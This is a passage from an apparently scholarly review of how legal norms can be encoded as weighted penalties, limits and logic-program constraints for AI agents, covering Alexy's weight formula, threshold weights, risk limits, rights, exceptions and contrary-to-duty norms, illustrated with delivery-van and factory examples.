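$I$ is how seriously one of the two decisions would interfere with the principle: 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. $A$ is the principle's importance regardless of the case. $R$ is the reliability of the assumptions behind the assessment: 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. The first principle takes precedence if the result is above 1, and the second if it is below 1.

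Alexy applied the formula to a German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. In Alexy's analysis, the Federal Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with free expression, which gives a 4, and "born murderer", in its satirical context, as at most a moderate interference with the officer's personal rights, which gives a 2. With everything else equal, the result is 4/2 = 2, so free expression outweighs his personal rights and the magazine doesn't have to pay for that insult. The court considered "cripple" a serious interference, so the result is 4/4 = 1, a tie, and the court let the damages for the second insult stand.

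Alexy's three factors roughly match gravity, legal importance and confidence, the three meanings of strictness. The formula keeps them separate, so a court can revise one without changing the others, and a designer could record weights the same way. But $I$ changes with every case, much as the size of a violation does, so the formula doesn't produce a fixed weight that an agent could reuse across cases.

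The numbers also look more precise than they are. An interference gets a 4 only after a judge has decided that it is serious. The choice of scale can also change the outcome. Suppose one principle faces a serious interference on plausible assumptions and another faces a moderate interference on certain ones. On Alexy's scale they tie, because 4 × 1/2 and 2 × 1 both equal 2. If light, moderate and serious were 1, 2 and 3 instead, the first would score 1.5 and lose.

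Many critics doubt that the things being balanced can be compared. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1988 that balancing was like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Alexy answers that the constitution supplies a common point of view, so judges can compare how serious each interference is under the constitution rather than comparing speech with dignity directly. People often agree about how serious an interference is. For instance, a health warning on cigarettes is a light burden on tobacco companies, while smoking is a serious danger to health.

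This answer is convincing when the two sides are far apart, as with the health warning. It is less convincing in cases like Cooter's example of a parent who has lost a child and can make no sense of the idea that money could make up for the loss. Eckersley would let an AI system leave such comparisons open by marking two outcomes as neither better, worse nor equal. The system still has to do something, such as wait, ask a person or choose at random, and Eckersley concedes that none of these is ideal.

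### How units change the weights

Whichever source a designer uses, a weight has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units of its constraint function. Suppose the van speeds for one minute and the penalty for speeding is 6. A program that checks once a second records 60 violations and a total penalty of 360. A program that treats the minute as one offence records a penalty of 6. If the company installs a sensor that takes ten readings a second, the first program's total rises to 3,600, although the van drives as before.

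One remedy is to multiply each reading by the time between checks, $\Delta t$:

$$\text{penalty} = w \sum_t v_t \, \Delta t$$

The total then no longer depends on the sensor. But ten minutes of speeding now carries ten times the penalty of one minute, even if a court would call each a single offence. Penalising each offence once has the opposite drawback, because once the van has started speeding, it can continue without further penalty. The fine in Haifa worked like this, and a parent who was half an hour late paid no more than one who was 11 minutes late.

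The traffic simulation by Tummala and Inclezan assigns penalty points for each step of the car's plan, where a step is one stretch of road between two locations on the map. On the emergency trip that received 15 points, 12 were for speeding on four stretches in a row. Dividing one of those stretches in two on the map would add 3 points for the same driving.

The car also receives two penalties for one act that breaks two rules, such as speeding down a "Do not enter" street. This makes sense if the rules protect against different dangers. But if two statutes repeat the same duty and the designer encodes both, the penalty doubles by accident.

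Changing the units of one function changes how its norm trades off against everything else. Suppose a van can speed, tailgate, or obey both norms and deliver fewer parcels. Both norms have a weight of 1.

| Option | Task score | Violation | Total with speed in mph | Total with speed in km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 | 3 mph (4.8 km/h) over the limit | 17 | 15.2 |
| Follow too closely | 20 | 4 feet too close | 16 | 16 |
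| Obey both norms | 15 | None | 15 | 15 |

The van speeds when its speed is measured in miles per hour, but follows too closely if a programmer switches to kilometres per hour without changing the weight. The switch multiplies the speeding constraint function by 1.6, which has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 1.6. Speeding then counts 1.6 times as much relative to parcels, following distance and every other norm, while the trade-off between parcels and following distance stays the same. To undo the change, the programmer has to divide the speeding weight by 1.6.

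Engineers often try to avoid this problem by dividing each violation by the largest one in their data, so that every function runs from 0 to 1. The weights then depend on the data. If the worst speeding on record is 20 mph over the limit and a new test drive reaches 40 mph over, the penalty for all other speeding halves.

Combining a total with an average causes a similar problem. Eckersley's example is a score that adds people's total wellbeing to their average wellbeing at a fixed exchange rate. A rate that seems sensible today could leave the average with almost no influence if new technology allowed a much larger population.

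A delivery company could make the same mistake by scoring its fleet on total parcels delivered minus 100 times the average number of violations per van. One extra violation by every van lowers the score by 100 points, whatever the fleet's size. With 10 vans, the violations produce a net gain only if the vans average more than 10 extra parcels each. With 1,000 vans, they produce a net gain even if only one van in five delivers a single extra parcel.

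## What can a weighted sum of penalties capture, and what does it miss?

Even with sensible weights and fixed units, an agent has to combine its violations into one number, which it has so far done by adding them. Addition works very well for some legal problems, but it also produces errors that no choice of weights can fix.

### A choice in every situation

A delivery van is waiting at a red light on a narrow street when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. The van can drive through the red light, mount the pavement, or stay put and block the ambulance. Suppose each option breaks a rule, with penalties of 9, 4 and 20 respectively. The van mounts the pavement because that has the smallest penalty. If the designer had made all three rules hard constraints, the van would have no permitted option.

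Infinite penalties also fail when every option breaks a rule. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models under a limit on their worst-case costs, points out that if no strategy can comply, every strategy is worth minus infinity. The agent then can't tell that driving onto the pavement is better than blocking an ambulance, whereas finite penalties let it rank the two.

People can also inspect the calculation. The van's log can record that the van mounted the pavement, for a penalty of 4, to avoid penalties of 9 and 20. If the city council thinks driving slowly through an empty junction would have been safer than mounting a pavement, it knows which two weights to dispute.

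Weighted sums are also convenient. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against fixed penalties for requirements that a system must meet, but they grant that a weighted sum works with ordinary training software and adds almost no overhead to training.

### How large a weight guarantees compliance

In some settings a weighted sum can guarantee full compliance. Suppose the agent has a finite number of strategies and at least one of them never violates a norm. Call the best task score among the violation-free strategies $S^*$. Another strategy $s$ has task score $S_s$ and an expected total violation $V_s$ above 0. If every norm has weight $w$, strategy $s$ loses to the best violation-free strategy whenever

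$$S_s - w V_s < S^*, \quad \text{which means} \quad w > \frac{S_s - S^*}{V_s}$$

The designer needs a weight that works against every violating strategy at once. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gain in task score that any of them offers over $S^*$, and let $V_{\min}$ be the smallest expected violation among them. Then it is enough that

$$w > \frac{\Delta}{V_{\min}}$$

With such a weight, each violating strategy has a penalty of at least $w V_{\min}$, which is more than $\Delta$ and so more than any gain from the violation. The best strategies are therefore all violation-free. This also holds when strategies are chosen at random, because a mixture that includes a violating strategy has a lower average score than the best violation-free strategy.

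Suppose the van can earn 15 points lawfully, 20 with a violation of size 2, or 27 with a violation of size 6. The largest gain is 12 and the smallest violation is 2, so any weight above 12/2 = 6 guarantees compliance. This is higher than necessary because the 12-point gain comes with the larger violation. The actual ratios of gain to violation are 5/2 and 12/6, so any weight above 2.5 is enough.

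*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) proved a result of this kind for agents that learn by trial and error and gave an algorithm for computing the weight. The algorithm finds the strategies that would be best at some weight, picks out the ones that fully satisfy the ethical requirements, and solves for the weight at which those are best in every situation the agent could be in. The proof assumes that a fully ethical strategy exists, which the paper connects to the philosophical principle that "ought implies can".

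They tried it on a small game in which an agent walks to a goal and finds rubbish in its way. It gets 20 points at the goal and loses 1 for each step before that. Throwing the rubbish at another agent breaks a norm and has an ethical score of −10, while putting it in a bin has an ethical score of +10. The algorithm found three strategies worth considering:

| Strategy | Average task score | Average norm score | Average score for good deeds | Best when the weight is |
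|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Obey the norm but ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

The threshold of 0.24 is the 2.40 points the agent gains by throwing the rubbish, divided by 10. A designer who only wants the agent to obey the norm could set the weight just above this threshold. Weights above 0.7 make the agent behave in ways the norm doesn't require and lower the task score by a further 1.68 points.

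*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) adapts the result to an agent with a single function for compliance with a set of norms. The guarantee covers only the situations included in the calculation. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) ran the algorithm on a simulated dilemma about pushing and rescuing people. A weight of 0.53 was enough when the agent always began from the same position, but the weight had to be 3.56 when it could begin anywhere. A designer who calculated the weight from ordinary starting positions would not have known that a higher one was needed.

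The exact algorithm also becomes impractical as the agent's world grows. *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, 2025) reports that an earlier study had to shrink a resource-gathering game to a three-by-four grid with two agents before the algorithm could handle it. The paper's alternative first trains agents that put the ethical aim before everything else, then searches for roughly the lowest weight at which ordinary agents behave equally well. It reports promising results with five agents on a full-sized map. But this search only shows that a weight worked in training, which is weaker than a proof.

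### Small violations and squared penalties

Real agents often choose from a continuous range of actions, in which case the shape of the constraint function matters. Suppose a van can exceed the speed limit by any amount, and each mile per hour over the limit adds 5 to its task score. If the violation is measured in miles per hour over the limit, any weight above 5 makes the penalty for speeding larger than the gain, so the van keeps to the limit.

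Suppose the designer squares the violation instead, so that serious speeding counts for much more than slight speeding. At $x$ mph over the limit, the van gets $5x - wx^2$, which is highest when $x = 5/(2w)$. With a weight of 5, the van drives 0.5 mph over the limit, and with a weight of 50, 0.05 mph over. No finite weight brings the excess to zero, because the penalty for a small enough excess is always smaller than the gain.

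*CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, states that smooth penalties such as squares typically match a true constraint only as the weight goes to infinity, while some penalties with a sharp corner at the legal limit match it at a finite weight. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that one penalty with such a corner does so once its weight reaches the largest *Lagrange multiplier*. A constraint's multiplier is the rate at which the agent's task score would rise if that constraint were slightly relaxed. In the speeding example, the multiplier is 5.

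Exceeding a speed limit by 0.05 mph hardly matters. A small excess matters more when the norm forbids any amount, as with a banned chemical in food. The designer can't solve this problem simply by choosing an enormous weight. According to *CSPO*, large weights make learning noisier and can make the agent overcautious.

### A violation that almost never happens

The threshold formula divides by the smallest expected violation. This is harmless when the agent's actions fully determine the violations, but it causes problems when violations also depend on chance.

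The gamble that Besanson uses against finite penalties shows how large the weight has to be. If the gamble pays $G$ with probability $1-e$ and otherwise brings a penalty of $M$, it is worth $(1-e)G - eM$ on average. Playing safe earns 0, so the penalty deters the agent only if

$$M > \frac{(1-e)\,G}{e}$$

With $G$ at 100, $M$ has to be above 9,900 when the risk of violation is 1 percent, and above 99,900 when the risk is 0.1 percent. Each tenfold drop in the risk requires a penalty about ten times as large, so no single penalty works at every level of risk.

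The right-hand side is the threshold formula again, with $(1-e)G$ as the gain and $e$ as the expected violation, so a designer who knows $e$ can still calculate a sufficient penalty. Besanson claims only that finite penalties fail in some cases, and says the example doesn't show that a reward function can never represent a constraint.

But the designer's estimate of $e$ may be wrong. Suppose the designer expects a risk of 1 percent and doubles the required penalty to be safe, setting $M$ at 20,000. The agent will then gamble whenever the risk is below 100/20,100, or about 0.5 percent. If the true risk is 0.4 percent, the agent gambles, and a fleet that faces the choice 10,000 times a day commits about 40 violations daily.

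The agent may not know the risk either. If it learns from experience and the risk is 0.1 percent per attempt, it has a 37 percent chance of seeing no violation in its first 1,000 attempts. It may then estimate the risk as zero, which makes the expected penalty zero no matter how large the penalty is. Better estimates would help, for instance from accident statistics or simulations that deliberately include rare events.

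Still, an agent that accepts a tiny risk isn't always making a mistake. Every trip by a delivery van carries some chance of injuring someone. If the penalty for an injury is a billion points and a trip is worth 20, the agent would keep the van in the depot unless the risk was below two in 100 million. A penalty that rules out all of Besanson's gambles would also rule out driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the general problem, in which tiny probabilities of violating an extremely weighty constraint dominate every decision.

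### Putting a ceiling on the task score

The required penalty also grows with $G$. If the task score has no upper limit, an agent may eventually find a gain large enough to outweigh the penalty for any violation, so designers can cap the score.

A cap gives a useful guarantee even when nobody has worked out the risks in advance. Suppose the task score always lies between 0 and $R$, a violation carries a penalty of $M$, and at least one strategy is violation-free. That strategy is worth at least 0, so the agent's best strategy must be too. If the best strategy commits a violation with probability $p$, it is worth at most $R - pM$. Therefore

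$$R - pM \ge 0, \quad \text{so} \quad p \le \frac{R}{M}$$

With a ceiling of 100 and a penalty of 100,000, the best strategy has at most a 0.1 percent chance of a violation. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves a related result for agents with a budget of total violations. Above a certain penalty, the best strategy keeps the chance of exceeding the budget below a chosen level, and with an infinite penalty it never exceeds the budget.

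The cap therefore lets a penalty limit risk, but not eliminate it. For this limit to hold, the agent also has to estimate its risks correctly, because the proof covers only the strategy that is actually best.

A ceiling of 100 also has a drawback, because a van that reaches it by noon has no incentive to deliver the rest of its parcels. The designer could instead let the score rise ever more slowly towards 100, so that each parcel still adds something, but later parcels would add so little that even a minor penalty could stop the van from delivering them.

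Constraints that apply to every step are easier to handle. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) shows that, if compliance is possible, an agent with such constraints can be trained on an equivalent problem that has bounded rewards and no constraints. In that setting, whether a step complies depends only on the current situation and the action, so an agent that can observe both could check before acting. A ban on entering a park fits this setting, but a duty not to cause an accident doesn't, because whether an accident happens also depends on what other people do.

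### The plan that no price selects

Suppose an agent that schedules production at a factory can shut it down, run it at half capacity or run it at full capacity. These plans earn 0, 4 and 10 and emit 0, 5 and 10 tonnes of a pollutant, respectively. The law caps emissions at 5 tonnes, so the factory should run at half capacity.

Suppose the designer sets a penalty of $p$ per tonne. Half capacity is then worth $4 - 5p$, full capacity is worth $10 - 10p$, and shutting down is worth 0. Half capacity is at least as good as shutting down only if $p$ is at most 0.8, and at least as good as full capacity only if $p$ is at least 1.2. No value of $p$ meets both conditions.

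| Plan | Total at 0.8 per tonne | Total at 1.0 per tonne | Total at 1.2 per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half capacity | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Full capacity | 2 | 0 | −2 |

If the penalty weight is below 1, the factory runs at full capacity and breaks the law. If it is above 1, the factory shuts down, which the law doesn't require. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same result for a problem with a continuous range of choices. As the weight rises, the best choice jumps from one end of the range to the other without stopping at the legal limit.

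The designer's mistake was to penalise all emissions, when the norm forbids only those above 5 tonnes. A constraint function should return 0 for any plan that respects the norm. The violations are then 0, 0 and 5, and the totals are 0, 4 and $10 - 5w$, so any weight above 1.2 selects half capacity. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism. The example therefore shows the risk of penalising a harmful quantity itself and hoping that the right weight will produce the legal limit.

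Even if a weighted sum penalises only violations, there are some compromises it will never select. Suppose a company makes night deliveries, and Elm Street and Oak Street each have a noise limit. Sending all the vans down one street causes 10 minutes of excess noise there and none on the other. Dividing them between the streets makes the round longer and causes 6 minutes of excess noise on each. With weights $a$ and $b$ for the two streets, the penalty for dividing the vans is $6a + 6b$. For that to be no worse than using either street alone, it must be at most $10a$ and at most $10b$. Adding these conditions gives $12(a+b) \le 10(a+b)$, which is impossible for positive weights.

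Whatever the weights, the agent sends every van down one street. Many residents would think it fairer to share the noise. Squaring the minutes would favor sharing, since $6^2 + 6^2 = 72$ is less than $10^2 = 100$, but it would also leave small violations with almost no penalty.

Duties to divide one's time cause a similar problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana et al., 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. The designer gives it 1 point for each moment at the base and chooses how many points each region earns. If either region earns more than 1, the agent goes to the region that earns the most and stays there. If both earn less than 1, it shuttles between the base and one region and can neglect the other. If both earn exactly 1, it gets the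 same points wherever it goes, so it has no reason to divide its time as required. A security robot with a legal duty to check two exits would have the same problem.

### Many small violations against one grave one

A company's dispatch agent has one clerk, who has an hour left before a deadline. The clerk can either arrange a legally required brake inspection for one van or file 101 overdue mileage forms. The inspection has a weight of 100 and each form has a weight of 1. Skipping the inspection adds a penalty of 100 and leaving the forms unfiled adds 101, so the agent has the clerk file the forms, and the van goes out with unchecked brakes.

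If at most 1,000 forms can be overdue at once, a weight above 1,000 for the brake duty solves the problem. But the weight needed depends on the size of the company. When the company grows and 5,000 forms can be overdue at once, the old weight is too low, although neither law has changed.

The higher weight can also fail when the grave violation is only a risk. Suppose the constraint function now counts cases of faulty brakes reaching the road, each with a weight of 1,001, and skipping the inspection has a 1 percent chance of causing one. The expected penalty for skipping is about 10, so the agent skips the inspection to avoid 11 late forms.

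Making each extra unfiled form count for less than the one before only increases the number of forms needed to outweigh the brakes. If the penalty for $n$ unfiled forms is the square root of $n$, it takes more than 10,000 of them to outweigh a brake duty with weight 100. Eckersley makes the same point about population ethics, where any score that keeps rising with total wellbeing will eventually rank an enormous population with lives barely worth living above a smaller, very happy one. A penalty that levels off, say at 50, does prevent forms from ever outweighing the brakes, but once the penalty is near that ceiling, the agent has almost no reason to file any more forms.

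But adding up small violations is sometimes right. A restaurant that misses one fridge-temperature record has probably just been careless, but one that misses 101 may well be serving unsafe food. The danger comes from the pattern rather than the individual lapses, so the designer should encode the pattern as its own norm. No number of late forms should count for more than the brakes, so a priority ordering fits that case better than any weight.

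### Limits instead of prices

In *constrained optimisation*, the designer sets a maximum average violation for each norm, and the computer finds the strategy with the highest task score within those limits.

The most common way to solve such a problem still uses weights, but the computer sets them, so nobody has to guess what a tonne of emissions is worth in parcels or profit. Each weight starts at zero, rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is well under. If the company doubles the points for a parcel, the limit stays the same and the weights adjust when the agent is retrained.

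Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed weights with self-adjusting ones on a small classification task, in which a model's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 fixed weights covering six orders of magnitude. The 14 lowest fell short of the target, and the six highest overshot it, reaching 75 percent or more. With self-adjusting weights, the designer still had to choose how fast they adjusted, but when the researchers tried the same 20 values as speeds, 15 of them brought the model to the target. There, the model was 84 percent accurate, compared with 74 percent for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. The researchers concede that a finer search between two of the fixed weights might have found one that worked.

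Their other argument is about accountability. A stated limit is either met or not, so an inspector can check it, and anyone who loosens it has visibly changed the requirement. Lowering a weight loosens the requirement just as effectively, but it looks like routine tuning. This matters for law because the people bound by a norm have an interest in knowing who relaxed it.

Separate limits also handle the example of the brakes and the forms. If the limit on skipped inspections is zero and the limit on late forms is 150, the agent has the inspection done, and no number of forms can change that. But if both limits are zero, the clerk can't satisfy them and the method has no solution. Ramirez and colleagues note that a weight that never stops rising is often a sign of impossible limits. The weighted sum would still have produced a choice, so a designer may want to keep one as a fallback for such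 cases.

### Lawful on average

A limit on an average can permit behaviour that the law forbids. In the factory example, the agent could toss a coin each day to choose between shutting down and running at full capacity. On average it would emit 5 tonnes and earn 5, compared with the 4 it earns at half capacity. Constrained optimisation with a limit of 5 tonnes on average emissions therefore ranks the coin toss above half capacity, although the factory would exceed the daily cap half the time. This may be acceptable if the law caps the annual total. If it caps each day, the designer has to limit the average *excess* over the cap to zero. The coin toss breaks that limit because its average excess is 2.5 tonnes.

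The post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that when a decision problem limits averages, the best strategy may have to make random choices like this, whereas a weighted sum always has a best strategy that doesn't. So even with the ideal weights, an agent that simply maximises the sum may not find the right strategy, because other strategies tie with it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues get around this by adjusting the weights while the agent works. If the agent neglects a region, that region's weight rises until the agent goes there, and the agent provably meets its quotas over the long run.

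The post also observes that randomising is hard to defend to the people it affects, and mentions autonomous driving as an application where questions of accountability would arise. A company could hardly justify to a court that its van passed the school bus because a random choice allowed it that day.

Averages can hide a few very bad games, even when nobody intends the agent to behave randomly. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* compared three agents in a survival game where killing harmless creatures is a quick way to get food. One agent had a fixed weight on kills, one had a limit on its average number of kills, and one got credit for its task score only in games with no more than one kill. The comparison used versions that earned similar scores, with about 2,400 games for each. The agent with the fixed weight killed more than once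 in 13.8 percent of games, the one with the average limit in 1.3 percent, and the one with the per-game limit in 0.4 percent.

The first of those figures makes weights look worse than they should, because that agent earned slightly more than the others and killed nearly twice as often overall. Comparing the other two agents is fairer, because they had almost the same score and rate of killing. The limit per game still reduced the number of bad games by about two thirds.

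The researchers want to keep averages for some constraints. For something like a power budget, the average is the right target because light use on one day makes up for heavy use on another. But if the agent kills a creature in one game, behaving well in the next doesn't make up for it.

### Limits on the probability of a violation

A designer can also limit how likely a violation is. In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) proposes simulating each candidate strategy many times under varied conditions and recording how often it breaks a constraint. A strategy is admissible only if its estimated probability of violation is below one threshold and its *tail risk*, the average loss in its worst runs, is below another. The system compares expected benefits only among the strategies that pass.

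A 1 percent limit on the chance of exceeding the daily cap rules out the factory's coin toss, which exceeds the cap half the time, but allows running at half capacity. If the agent may randomise, it will run at full capacity one day in a hundred, the most the limit allows. The limit also applies regardless of the payoff. In Besanson's example, an agent with a 0.1 percent limit refuses a gamble with a 1 percent risk, whether the payoff is 100 or 100 million. It accepts a gamble with a 0.05 percent risk if the payoff is positive, but the designer has now openly chosen to allow that level of risk.

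The designer has to verify that a strategy is within the limit, which takes many simulated runs when the limit is low. A designer needs about 3,000 runs without a violation to be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 0.1 percent. The simulation must also resemble the real world, or the runs provide little evidence about the actual risk.

The designer also has to specify what period the limit covers. An agent that takes a 0.1 percent risk in each of 1,000 decisions has a 63 percent chance of committing at least one violation, even though each decision is within the limit. A limit for the whole year would prevent that, but then the same manoeuvre could be allowed in January and forbidden in December because the agent has already taken all the risk it is allowed for the year.

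A limit on probability alone also doesn't account for how serious a violation is. Driving one mile per hour over the speed limit and driving 40 over each count as one violation, which is one reason for Duffey's second threshold. Like a limit on averages, a limit on probability can't be used to choose a strategy when every strategy exceeds it.

### Rights as prices

Some people would object on principle to weighing rights against benefits. They would say an agent shouldn't violate a right, however large the benefits. Suppose delivery vans could work faster by filming through people's front windows to see who is at home. An agent with a weight on privacy will start filming once there are enough parcels to deliver. Raising the weight increases the number of parcels needed, but a large enough number will still override the householder's right.

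In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) similarly separate an AI system's goals from its safety constraints. They base the constraints on negative rights (such as the right to life and the protection of property), which protect people from interference. The system predicts which of its plans would violate these rights and eliminates those plans before choosing among the rest. A plan counts as a violation if an official system of adjudication would judge it to be one. Responsibility for positive rights, such as a right to education, stays mostly with the state.

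Restricting the constraints to negative rights makes it less likely that the agent will run out of permitted options. An agent can usually respect a right against interference by leaving people alone, whereas two duties to help may be impossible to fulfil at once. But doing nothing can also violate a right against interference, for example when an agent is driving a van at 30 mph and will hit someone unless it brakes or steers.

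If a weight is above the threshold derived earlier, the agent never violates the right, and a householder would see no difference between that agent and one with an absolute ban. Defenders of weights can therefore argue that a weight is only a calculating device. But the threshold may no longer hold when the task becomes more valuable or a new strategy appears, and the agent's design includes no way to warn the householder that this has happened.

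Their better reply is that no system can be certain a plan will respect everyone's rights, so one that eliminates plans needs a threshold for how likely a violation must be. If any chance of a violation eliminates a plan, the van can never leave the depot, but if only certainty does, the ban almost never applies. Any threshold in between is a number that someone has to choose by weighing the benefits of driving against the danger to pedestrians. Duffey makes this point about safety filters generally, calling the choice of threshold "inherently value-laden".

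This reply refutes the claim that rights keep numbers out of the design, but it doesn't show that the number should be a weighted penalty. A weighted penalty lets the van put people at more risk when a delivery round is more profitable, while a limit on risk does not. That is a good reason to use limits for rights and to keep weights for norms where people accept that a large enough benefit can justify a violation, such as minor parking rules.

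## How are exceptions, conflicts and priorities between laws represented?

An agent uses a strictness weight to judge how bad it is to break a norm that applies. When two laws conflict, however, lawyers usually ask first whether both apply. Three old maxims help them decide. Under *lex specialis* the more specific law prevails, under *lex superior* the law from the higher authority, and under *lex posterior* the more recent law. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) treats these maxims as the source of the ranking between rules in a legal program.

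In the stock example of specificity, one norm forbids eating with your fingers, and another requires anyone served asparagus to eat it with their fingers. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) points out that authority and date can't resolve this conflict because nobody knows who made these norms or when. The more specific norm takes priority over the general one, so a guest served asparagus should eat it with their fingers.

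The maxims can also contradict each other. *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences* gives the example of a creditor who has taken possession of a ship and wants to know whether her claim on it is legally secure. Under the American Uniform Commercial Code, possession is enough, but the Ship Mortgage Act requires her to file a statement, which she hasn't done. The code is newer, but the act has higher authority because it is federal law, so the maxims favor different laws. The program reaches no conclusion until someone ranks the maxims.

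To apply the maxims, a program needs each norm's date, source and scope. Dates are easy to store, yet *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a review of software that checks business processes against the law, found only two studies that took the timing of laws into account. Scope is harder, because often neither law is more specific. For example, a delivery van outside a school falls under both a rule for delivery vans on any street and a rule for any vehicle outside a school.

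*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) calls *lex specialis*, the maxim that a specific norm overrides a general one, a "red herring". It argues that a general norm applies to specific cases only by a plausible inference, which holds unless something contradicts it. On this view, a conflicting specific norm defeats the inference, so no separate maxim is needed to prefer the specific norm.

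### An exception leaves no cost

A norm that loses under one of these maxims doesn't apply, so nobody has violated it. The same is true of a norm with an exception. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, take an example from Plato's *Republic*. People ought to return what they have borrowed, but not if they borrowed a weapon and its owner has since gone mad. Someone who keeps the weapon has done nothing wrong. The constraint function therefore needs a switch:

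$$v = (1 - e) \times \text{size of the breach}$$

Here $e$ is 1 if the exception holds and 0 otherwise.

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) suggests giving more specific norms higher weights, so that an agent obeys the specific norm when it conflicts with a general one. Suppose the ban on eating with your fingers has a weight of 1 and the norm of eating asparagus with your fingers has a weight of 2. A guest served asparagus gets a penalty of 1 for using their fingers and 2 for using a fork, so they correctly use their fingers but still get a penalty of 1. An agent that also chose the menu would avoid asparagus to avoid that penalty. The logic also lets an encoder write the exception into the ban's condition, which removes the remaining penalty.

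An exception can also apply to an assumption that a norm depends on. In another of Piazza and Sabatini's examples, employed people ought to file a tax form, and a program assumes that an adult is employed unless she is a university student. If told that Mary is a student, the program withdraws the assumption that she is employed and no longer concludes that she ought to file.

### The fence

The opposite mistake is to treat a violation as an exception. The standard test case is a set of rules for holiday cottages, which Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, encode as a logic program:

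1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
3. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

The rule about white fences is a *contrary-to-duty norm*, which applies only when someone has broken another norm. Standard deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation, can't express it because in that logic a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban on fences.

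Merging the first two rules into "no fence unless it is white" turns the fallback into an exception and legalises white fences. Suppose an agent managing an inland cottage gains 0.5 points from a fence because guests like privacy, and loses 0.1 for painting it white. Under the merged rule, a white fence scores 0.4, so the agent builds one. If the ban and the colour rule are separate norms with a weight of 1 each, a white fence scores 0.5 − 0.1 − 1 = −0.6, so the agent builds nothing. If a previous owner left a fence that can't be removed this season, the agent paints it, because leaving it unpainted scores 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.

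The permission for seaside cottages to have fences can't be violated, but it works as a true exception because it switches off the ban on fences. It must also switch off the colour rule, which is a fallback for when someone breaks the ban. A fence by the sea breaks no duty, so the fallback doesn't apply and the owner may paint the fence green.

With a weight of 1 for each norm, the penalties are:

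| | Inland | By the sea |
|---|---|---|
| No fence | 0 | 0 |
| White fence | 1 | 0 |
| Fence of another colour | 2 | 0 |

Fallback duties apply to delivery vans too. A van should not scrape a parked car, but if it does, it should stop and leave contact details, although doing so doesn't make the scrape lawful.

Engesser and Ciabattoni observe that a weighted sum handles such pairs correctly with any positive weights. If the first duty has weight $w_1$ and the fallback has weight $w_2$, breaking both incurs a penalty of $w_1 + w_2$, which is always more than the $w_1$ for breaking only the first. This guarantee covers only penalties, not the rewards the agent loses by complying. If the van loses 10 points of deliveries by stopping to leave a note and the fallback has a weight of 3, it drives off. Raising the weight on scraping cars wouldn't make it stop, because it has already incurred that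 penalty. The fallback's own weight would have to be more than 10. Engesser and Ciabattoni also warn that when several norms interact, the designer still has to choose the weights with care.

### Six kinds of obligation

Hatschka and colleagues use answer set programming to write norms as *weak constraints*, conditions that a combination of facts may meet, but with a penalty. In their notation, `O(a)` means that act a is obligatory, `Do(a)` means that the agent does it, and a minus sign means "definitely not". The brackets contain a weight `w` and a level `l`.

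| Kind of obligation | Encoding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | `:~ -O(a). [w:l]` | Meet a friend for dinner |
| Conditional | `:~ -O(a), condition. [w:l]` | Wear a suit if the event is formal |
| One of several acts | `:~ -O(a), -O(b). [w:l]` | Bring dessert or salad |
| All of several acts | `:~ not Conj. [w:l]`, where `Conj` is true if every part is obligatory | Bring both |
| With an exception | `:~ -O(a), not Exception. [1:2]` | Have no fence, unless by the sea |
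| Contrary-to-duty | `:~ -Do(a), -O(b). [1:2]` | Paint the fence if you have one |

The program adds the weight whenever everything before the full stop is true, which here means when an obligation is missing, not when one is broken. This still penalizes violations because a set of shared rules excludes any combination in which an act is obligatory but the agent doesn't do it. If the agent skips the act, no remaining combination contains the obligation, so the program adds the weight. For a prohibition such as the fence ban, the obligatory act is refraining from something.

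In the encoding with an exception, `not` means negation as failure, so the ban still applies if nobody has recorded whether a cottage is by the sea. This default is more cautious than the one under which the van with the dirty camera did not have to stop.

### Weights within ranked levels

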